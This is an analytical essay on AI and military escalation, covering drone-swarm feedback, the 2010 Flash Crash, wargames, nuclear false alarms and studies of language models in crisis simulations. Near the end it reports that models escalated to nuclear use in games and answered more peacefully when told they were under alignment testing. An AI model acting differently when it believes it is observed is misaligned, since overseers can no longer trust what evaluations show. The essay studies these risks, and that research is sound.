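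Distance limits how short the steps can be. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 100 metres in two seconds, so two-second replies are plausible between swarms at close range. If each reply is a missile that flies for 20 minutes, and the other side waits for it to land, 26 replies take almost nine hours even if the machines decide instantly. (A system that responds as soon as it detects a launch does not have to wait, so distance protects only sides that hold back until they have been hit.)

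Forces also run out of weapons. Altmann and Sauer mention a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that the US Defense Department demonstrated in October 2016. Suppose two armed swarms of that size meet, one side launches a single drone, and *g* is 1.2. After 20 launches, in under 40 seconds, the side whose turn comes next needs 38 drones but has only 18 left. The fight is then mostly over, with heavy losses of equipment and perhaps no deaths. It can become a war only if other units join in. Whether they join automatically depends on how each force has linked its units, and a commander can choose to link them loosely.

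### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 2010 is the usual evidence that interacting programs can escalate out of control in practice. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

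At 2.32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the regulators' findings, explains that this was dangerous because the program's own sales added to the volume, which made it sell faster.

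In terms of *g*, the program could speed itself up only if each contract it sold led to more than 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9 per cent of 11.1 is 1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, helped to produce that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2.45:27, according to the regulators, but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 9 per cent, that volume alone would require the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, about twelve times the number those traders had absorbed.

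By then there were too few real buyers. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW, gives the totals. Between 2.32 and 2.45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000.

At 2.45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that selling pressure eased, buying interest grew, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2.45:33. The market then began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

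The crash is good evidence that programs can react to one another in a self-reinforcing way, but weaker evidence that people had no time to act. More than 13 minutes passed between the start of the sale and the pause, long enough for someone to cancel an order, and only the last seconds were too fast for anyone to follow. The crash also suggests that such a feedback loop can be stopped, because a simple rule seems to have stopped this one.

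*The Flash Crash*, a study that uses detailed records of E-Mini trading, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and that they traded as they had on the three previous days. White, however, says that competing high-frequency programs drove the market into the crash, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also blames interacting trading algorithms when it warns about military AI. This was the popular view at the time. The study reports a June 2010 survey in which more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named over-reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility.

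That result is hardly reassuring for armed forces. Programs that had caused no crash from Monday to Wednesday took part in one on Thursday because a large sale had changed market conditions, even though the programs were still trading the same way. Testing each program separately on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong.

Deliberate deception may have contributed too. The regulators did not blame manipulation, but American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. How much his orders contributed remains disputed. An enemy could use a similar method to provoke an automated force, and would have a stronger motive to do so.

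### Why the pause is hard to copy in war

The five-second pause probably contributed to the recovery, but its timing may make it look more effective than it was. SEC (2010) slides date the rebound from the pause, and IFM notes that the pause came exactly at the day's low. A rule triggered by a plunging market will often take effect near the bottom, even if prices were about to turn anyway. The pause also did not stop a second crisis, in the shares of individual companies, which began at about the same time. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

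Five seconds is also too short for people to work out what is going wrong. The pause seems to have interrupted the feedback mainly by letting buy orders build up while nobody could trade. This suggests that a halt can help even when it gives people no time to think.

Armies would find it much harder to arrange a pause like the one the CME imposed on E-Mini trading. The CME could stop every trader at once because they all used its system and had accepted its rules. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority stands above rival states. If one side's drones stop for five seconds and the other side's do not, the first side may lose them. Exchanges also reversed some of the damage afterwards by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of minutes earlier, but nobody can reverse the deaths caused by a missile strike.

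Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs trade thousands of times a day, while most weapons are never fired at an enemy. Unlike a flash crash, which can begin on any busy afternoon, a flash war requires two hostile forces close together, with weapons armed and permission to fire. Governments can usually see that situation developing for days.

### Fear of a faster rival

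Automated forces could also make war more likely even without a runaway exchange. The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic problem in 1960. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which was writing about nuclear weapons. It counted a weapon as destabilising if it added significant incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly before there was time to collect reliable information and weigh the options. Leaders who act on such incentives decide to attack, and may understand their situation perfectly well, whereas in a flash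 war machines fight before leaders have decided anything.

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. Let *K* be its loss if it strikes first and *L* its larger loss if the rival does. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Striking first then looks better when

p > K / L

If a government expects a loss of 6 from striking first (*K*) and 10 from being struck first (*L*), it has to be more than 60 per cent sure of an attack before striking looks sensible. If both sides then acquire swarms that can disable an airfield within minutes of launch, *K* might fall to 3, because a first strike destroys more of what the rival could send back, and *L* might rise to 12. The threshold would then be 25 per cent. The rival's threshold falls too, and each side knows this, so each has reason to raise its estimate of the probability of attack (*p*).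 Two governments that both want peace can reason their way into war like this even when every machine works as designed.

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous swarms would strengthen the temptation because swarms put none of the attacker's own soldiers at risk, may be cheap enough to throw away, and can overwhelm a defence by coming from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these features would be radically new by itself, and base their argument on the combination.

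The combination may also have the opposite effect. Thousands of cheap drones hidden in lorries and warehouses are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than 50 aircraft on two runways. A side with such a force loses less by waiting, so *L* falls and the threshold rises. Which effect is larger depends on whether a country uses its drones mainly to threaten its rival's weapons or to ensure that some of its own weapons survive.

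Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that software could give leaders more time by recognising a launch sooner. They would have longer to find out whether the warning is real, and less reason to strike on suspicion. Faster detection can therefore help to calm a crisis even when faster attacks make it worse. The most dangerous combination is probably a rival that can attack quickly and a warning system that is slow or unreliable. A government in that position might strike before a crisis had properly begun, because it expected to have no chance later.

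### Two wargames

Yuna Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran the best-known game about automated escalation and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They set it in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a regionally dominant China, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. They wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions would lead to machine-speed escalation.

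RAND's summary of its wargame lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the findings. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. Before the game, the team had wondered whether robots might simply destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting spread until it killed people in the scenario, which changed the game.

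This suggests that a fixed *g* is too simple. Governments may tolerate the loss of a hundred drones but respond far more strongly to the first deaths. An exchange in which equipment losses are shrinking could then start growing again because of human decisions.

The players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. A state that switches its weapons to automatic warns a rival that it will respond to an attack immediately, much as states once did by putting bombers on alert. The switch also removes the human decision when a mistake would do the most harm. After the game, RAND doubted that machines would interpret such signals well, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. A ship that turns away might be retreating or moving into a better firing position, and telling which may require knowing what a diplomat said that morning.

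RAND calls the study exploratory, and it should carry limited weight. The autonomous forces in the game were imaginary, so people had to decide how the forces would behave. Such a game can reveal a danger nobody had thought of, but it can't measure how likely the danger is or how strongly real systems would respond.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that claims about flash wars came from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them. In early 2023, CSIS tried to test them with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players ran a fictional country, Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Their briefings were identical except that one group received an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities and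 the other was told only that the extent of those capabilities was unknown.

In the first round, each player chose three responses to a crisis from a list of 24. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In both groups, more than 60 per cent of players combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, and none relied on military moves alone. CSIS concluded that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

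The experiment can't support a conclusion that broad. With 29 players split about evenly, it would fail about four times out of five to detect even a difference as large as 60 per cent of one group against 80 per cent of the other. It also compared players who knew about a rival's AI with players who didn't, so no group faced a rival without AI. Most importantly, no machine responded to another machine, so a flash war could not have happened in the game. CSIS had fixed Purple State's moves in advance, and Green State's players discussed theirs around a table.

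The players' comments are more useful. Those who did not know what Purple State's systems could do were uneasy, made more diplomatic approaches and wanted more surveillance to find out. Players in both groups worried that Purple State's automated warning systems might misclassify extra surveillance as preparation for an attack. A government could therefore provoke the reaction it fears by using surveillance to find out how likely that reaction is.

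CSIS argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This is less reassuring if the system can also fire a weapon, because a commander who expects to lose the fleet if the system misses an attack will set it to fire even when the estimated probability of an attack is low. CSIS expects a person to remain in the loop, which would prevent this. Language models add another difficulty, because the source of their escalation is unknown, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which was written after a game with AI players.

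### Why a skirmish may not become a war

Sceptics' best evidence is historical. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that so-called accidental wars result from deliberate decisions. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars that began because one side expected an immediate attack, the case that worried Schelling. He found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

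Three such wars in that time is a low count, which should lower anyone's estimate of how often fear alone starts wars. But in all three cases people had to order each attack, usually after hours or days of argument. If accidental wars have been rare because leaders had time to avoid them, the record is weak evidence of how often they would happen between forces that can attack without a human order. One of the three was also the First World War, so such wars can be very destructive even if they are rare.

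Leaders can also accept a loss without escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying that the likely death toll of about 150 was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Even the destruction of Iran Air 655 did not lead to war between Iran and the United States. If two swarms destroy each other in 40 seconds, their governments will probably face a similar choice, deciding at human speed whether to escalate over heavy losses of equipment.

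This seems to be the strongest objection to the idea that a flash war would become a general war in minutes, but it depends on the fighting staying local until leaders hear of it. If the first exchange automatically draws in missile batteries, aircraft and attacks on computer networks across a region, leaders will have many more deaths to respond to and less reliable information about who started it. Trump also had time to change his mind in 2019 because a strike takes hours to prepare.

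Horowitz doubts that armed forces would build such a system, because leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation, and military organisations test weapons strictly, want them to work, and like to keep control of them. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where caution is greatest, and says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He also expects the risk to be highest early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. Conventional drones and cyber tools are at that stage now in many countries, and a mistake with them looks less frightening to the people who approve them than a mistake with nuclear weapons.

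Governments are most willing to delegate authority to machines where exchanges move fastest. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that his country would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He acknowledged that a less cautious competitor might force the US to reconsider. Limiting delegation in this way keeps most weapons under human control, but it concentrates automation where people are least able to interrupt an exchange.

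What machines are permitted to do may matter more than how fast they are. Phalanx fires at missiles that are about to hit its ship. If two hostile ships within sight of each other both had Phalanx switched on, neither gun would set off the other, because neither treats the other ship as a target, so *g* in the model is zero. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already fire at the source of incoming fire. Two such systems can fight each other, because if one fires after a false detection, the other comes under real attack and fires back.

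Designers can also build restraint into systems that can shoot back. White wants these systems to respond to uncertainty by default with a defensive move, a non-physical measure, or a silent standby. He would have commanders require near-certainty before a system acts in an unclear crisis, but accept less when a ship is already under fire. Machines may follow such a rule more reliably than frightened people would, since a drone can take the first hit without anyone aboard being killed. The rule is riskier if the target is a crewed ship, or if an enemy learns exactly how much it can do without triggering a response.

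A rival also has no easy way to check how much autonomy a drone has been given. Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy may be set by ticking a box on a screen, so a restrained drone and an aggressive one look identical from outside. A government's restraint reassures a rival only if the rival believes it, and the government can reverse the choice in seconds. Players in RAND's wargame changed these settings during the conflict to show resolve.

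## Nuclear crises: warning time and AI advice

Most governments with nuclear weapons have promised that a person will decide whether to use them. In the worst case, though, a leader would have only a few minutes to judge a warning that came entirely from sensors and computers. AI could shorten or lengthen that time, and language models could supply some of the advice the leader hears.

### From launch to impact

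A ballistic missile fired from a silo in Russia takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine off the coast may take only 10 to 15 minutes. Several steps use up part of that time before anyone can decide how to respond.

Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within about a minute. Officers at a warning centre then assess the signal by checking whether the sensors are working, whether other sensors agree and where the missiles are heading. Ground radars can confirm an intercontinental attack only later, once the warheads have risen above the horizon. If the warning still looks real, a conference call brings in senior commanders, and someone has to find the president and explain the options. An order to retaliate then has to reach the launch crews in time for them to fire. The leader gets whatever is left:

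t(decide) = t(flight) − t(detect) − t(assess) − t(consult) − t(launch)

In the table, the flight times are realistic and the other figures are illustrative.

| Step | Intercontinental missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 12 min |
| Detecting the launch | 1 min | 1 min |
| Assessing the warning | 5 min | 5 min |
| Consulting commanders and reaching the leader | 3 min | 3 min |
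| Sending the order and launching | 5 min | 5 min |
| Left for the decision | 16 min | None (2 min short) |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. A submarine attack leaves no time to decide unless somebody shortens another step, and the assessment is the most tempting one to cut. An attacker could also combine land-based and submarine missiles, striking the capital first from submarines so that their shorter flight time sets the leader's deadline.

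### Launch on warning

This deadline matters only if the leader wants to retaliate before the warheads land. Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an attack, without waiting for an explosion to confirm it. A country might do this because its silos are in fixed, known places, so missiles left in them may not survive. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

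The earlier rule for missile defence also applies to launching on warning, which makes sense only when the probability that the attack is real is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). Here *F* is the harm from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and *M* is the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. A country with submarines at sea loses little by waiting, because they can retaliate days later. If *F* is 100 and *M* is 5, its leader should be more than 95 per cent sure before launching. A country that keeps all its warheads in silos might put *M* at 50, which lowers the threshold to 67 per cent. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, although more than half of its deployed warheads are on submarines.

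### Three false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, which National Security Archive documents put at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local glitch. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the president's emergency command plane took off.

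Officers contacted the satellite and radar operators directly and learned that their sensors had detected nothing. NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way. UPI (2019) explains that the system had treated a drill as a real attack. Several command posts had shown the same missiles because they received the same false data, so their agreement was not independent evidence. Eight minutes is a small part of an intercontinental missile's flight time, but if submarine missiles had been 12 minutes away, only four minutes would have remained to consult, decide and launch.

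The next year's alarm looked less convincing. The Black Vault reports that on 3 June 1980, screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. Operators suspected a fault because a real attack would not disappear and return a hundred times larger. The fault turned out to be in a computer chip. Missile crews had apparently already received launch warnings, and bomber crews were going to their aircraft.

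The computers produced almost the same false data again on 6 June. According to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines, but the command plane stayed where it was and officials did not call a full threat conference. People had learned from the false alarm three days earlier. Defense Secretary Harold Brown still told President Jimmy Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

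One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at about 3 a.m. reporting a Soviet attack, and was about to telephone the president when he heard that the report was false. Kimball dates the call to June 1980 and says that 2,200 missiles were reported. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to November 1979.

The Soviet Union had its own alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although it was too early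 for them to detect much.

Within about five minutes Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later said he had been far from certain. He knew he was right only when no missiles arrived. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. His report gave his superiors a reason to wait, but he could not have launched anything himself, and they might have doubted the warning too, so he can't be said to have prevented a war alone.

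### The same alarm in a crisis

All three alarms came when neither government had a strong reason to expect an attack that day, though 1983 was a tense year. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system produces a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the system never misses a real attack, an alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. (The American system did much worse than this in 1979 and 1980. By Kimball's count it had four false alarms within months.)

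In a severe crisis, the chance of attack on a given day might be 1 in 100. The same alarm would then be about 91 per cent likely to be real. That is above the threshold for the country that keeps all its nuclear weapons in silos and just below the threshold for the country with submarines. If officers then check a separate radar that would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and it shows nothing, the probability falls from 91 to about 9 per cent.

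These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few minutes of checking can matter so much. The second sensor must be independent of the first, and there must be time to read it. In 1979, another screen connected to the same computer would not have helped.

### How AI could take minutes away

AI can shorten a nuclear decision without controlling nuclear weapons. Some satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A satellite that detects nuclear launches may also track conventional missiles, which makes it a useful target in a conventional war. Software that proposes hundreds of targets a day could include a radar because it guides air defences, and a hurried reviewer might not notice that the radar also warns of nuclear attack.

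People can create this danger without AI. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That attack left other radars working, but a fast campaign might disable several within hours, before the attacker's political leaders realised how it looked to the other side. A government that lost its warning sensors this quickly could reasonably wonder whether a nuclear strike would follow.

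If a country loses its warning satellites, it may have to wait for ground radars, which might detect an intercontinental attack 15 minutes before impact. With five minutes needed for assessment, three for consultation and five for launching, the leader has two minutes to decide instead of 16.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which a race to develop AI could speed up the automation of warfare in general, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and so make it more tempting to delegate the launch decision itself to AI. This is an argument about incentives, and no government has announced that it has delegated that decision to AI.

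### How AI could give minutes back

The opposite argument is that software could give the leader more time by speeding up the assessment. If it can compare the readings of every satellite and radar in one minute instead of five, the leader gets four more minutes. In the intercontinental case, the time for a decision rises from 16 minutes to 20. In the submarine case, a shortfall of two minutes becomes two minutes to decide. Recognising a launch sooner, which Horowitz says software could do, would also add time, but satellites already detect launches so quickly that most of the possible saving is in the assessment.

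The false alarms suggest that software could do some of that work well without having to guess what the Soviet leaders were thinking. In 1979 it could have compared the missiles on the screens with the raw sensor readings and found that they did not match. In 1980 a simple rule could have flagged a count that jumped from zero to 200.

Petrov's case is harder because his satellites really had recorded flashes that looked like launches, so a model trained to recognise launches might also have classified them as launches. He doubted the warning partly because it did not fit his idea of a sensible attack. Programmers could write that idea into the software, but an enemy who knew about it could evade it by beginning with a small attack.

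James Johnson's objection that models do badly when data is sparse is strongest for nuclear war. In an article for CSIS, he points out that such a system would depend on simulations, which would include only the attacks its developers had imagined. He also warns that a false positive in an unfamiliar situation could set off an escalatory spiral. If a system takes one minute but is wrong more often than the officers it replaces, the leader does not really gain four minutes, because someone needs that time to check its output.

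Surrounding institutions also have to leave the extra minutes to the leader. A government might instead add another round of approvals, or set an earlier deadline for the decision because the assessment is faster. Leaders under time pressure may also accept a confident assessment without asking what it is based on, as the pilots in the automation-bias experiments did with a false fire warning.

In the example, better software can save at most the five minutes spent on assessment, while losing the satellites takes away 14 minutes. Faster analysis therefore helps most when the sensors are intact and the flight time is short. If a conventional war is destroying the sensors, the software saves too little time to make up for the loss. Whether leaders end up with more or less time to decide depends less on how good the software is than on whether each side leaves the other's warning systems alone.

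Leaders do not have to decide within the warning time if their country can retaliate after absorbing an attack, because they can wait for an explosion to confirm the warning. AI could undermine that ability by helping a rival find the country's submarines at sea. Leaders who merely believed that their submarines were no longer hidden would have the same reason to hurry.

### Early experiments with language models

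Language models are already entering military planning, though not nuclear launch decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for systems that summarise intelligence or draft courses of action. One of these systems, Thunderforge, is a planning tool for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and people oversee its output. Even without authority over weapons, such a tool could influence a nuclear crisis by shaping the options that advisers present to a leader.

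In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how models behave in such crises by having them act as the military and foreign-policy decision-makers of invented countries. The models could choose actions ranging from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, some of it sudden and hard to predict. It also reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most models took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. Rivera's study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

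*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a crisis game. The researchers put 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis near Taiwan, in which an American carrier group met many small Chinese militia vessels. In the second half, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

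The game had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels, and it did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

The models were also poor imitations of a group of advisers. Their simulated discussions contained little disagreement, and describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Lamparth and colleagues write only that models *can* be more aggressive than experts, though later accounts sometimes say the study found that they simply were. In the first half of the game, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. The game had no nuclear options. All three models are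 now old, so these results are mainly useful as history.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put newer models in charge of nuclear-armed rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

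At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it. Payne had included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and these turned GPT-5.2's final nuclear warning and expanded nuclear campaign into all-out war. The opponent saw only the result. Both choices were already so close to the top of the escalation ladder that a small accident could lead to all-out war.

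No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Threats did little to calm opponents, who de-escalated after a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all its games against other models without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, where tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. The deadline was a number of turns and did not reduce the model's time to compute its answer, so these results are not evidence that haste makes models dangerous. The model was responding to the prospect of a final defeat. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects.

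The scoring is a bigger problem because it rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear weapons also gained an advantage against conventional forces. Payne concludes that the results support the strategist Herman Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but the rules had partly built in that leverage. The models could also read that one leader was unpredictable and tolerated high risks and, in some scenarios, that their opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win might also have used nuclear weapons often, since nobody dies in the game, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

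### Tests on newer models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to recommend one action in each of a large set of expert-written scenarios. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

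Part of the gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's two players made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and from crises that build up over many turns.

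The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once and got a nuclear threat would not know that the next answer might have recommended diplomacy.

The answers also depended on the country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that real doctrines differ, so this is not necessarily a bias. But staff who used such a model to predict an opponent's next move could get a higher estimate of the danger from North Korea just by entering its name. That estimate feeds into the decision whether to strike first.

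The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. It also gives models no option to ask for more information, which the officers at NORAD needed to do in 1979. Four of its seven authors work for Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge. They do not endorse using models for nuclear decisions, and they have released their prompts and answers for others to check.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in an imaginary board game, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate.

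Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs when the country was already winning easily. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that scenario in any of the four languages, but it launched in 90 per cent of English runs when the country was losing badly. GPT-5.2 and some other models launched in nearly every condition. The rules made launching the best move, so the test shows whether a model holds back when a game rewards mass killing. It is weak evidence of how a model would advise in a crisis where the other side can shoot back. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

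Framing affects models in less artificial settings too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which uses a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight models it tested escalated more when the prompt framed the crisis around coercion.

An experiment on ordinary war tested the newest models in these studies. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 12,800 answers covered every combination of high and low chances of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, with a drop for every model.

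This is a problem for all the experiments. A model that identifies a scenario as a safety test may respond more peacefully than it would in a command post, and one that identifies it as a game may respond more aggressively. Chupilkin's result does not show which effect is larger in the nuclear studies, and his scenarios do not involve nuclear weapons.

These studies are good evidence that a model's advice can change with the wording, the language, the country and the run, but weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. None of them tests whether a model can examine a sudden warning from several sensors, detect that something is wrong with it, and report the problem within a minute. The argument for more decision time depends on that ability.

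### Promises of human control

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In December 2024 the US Congress added a similar principle to its annual defence law, which states that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

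By 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised some form of human control: the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The exceptions were Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

The differences in wording matter for AI advice. If software assessed a warning with no human involvement and a president then ordered a launch, that would appear to break the 2022 promise, because the assessment informed the decision, but it would not clearly break the Lima statement, because a person still decided. Neither text specifies how much time or independent information the person must have, so a leader with two minutes and a single confidence score could satisfy the Lima wording without meaningful control.

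*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It concedes that delegating launch decisions to software could make them more rational, but also cites the argument that software built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

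It cites the Soviet "Dead Hand" system as the precedent. As former Soviet officers later described it, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. On that account, the system was closer to pre-authorisation than to full automation, because people still took the last step.

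Dead Hand may also have given Soviet leaders more time. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A state without submarines might want the same reassurance today and consider replacing the officers with software. Other governments would have no easy way to find out if it had replaced them.

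## Limits set in advance, pauses and rules

A government can decide what its own machines may do, though it cannot easily check how much authority a rival has given to its machines. White wants to put humans before the loop, so that a commander mainly sets the machines' limits before the fighting. He also recommends cautious defaults, tests and audits. Each of these measures either reduces speed or takes staff time, and each can fail in ways that its users may not notice.

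### Limits on place, time, targets and shots

A commander can confine a weapon to an area on a map, switch it off after a set time, restrict it to certain kinds of target and cap the number of attacks it makes. The limits on area and time work even when the software misreads its sensor data. A drone that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles cannot hit a bus outside its area or after its time is up. The limits also don't slow the weapon's reactions, because it can still act at once within them. However, it cannot attack a real target that drives out of the area or turns up too late.

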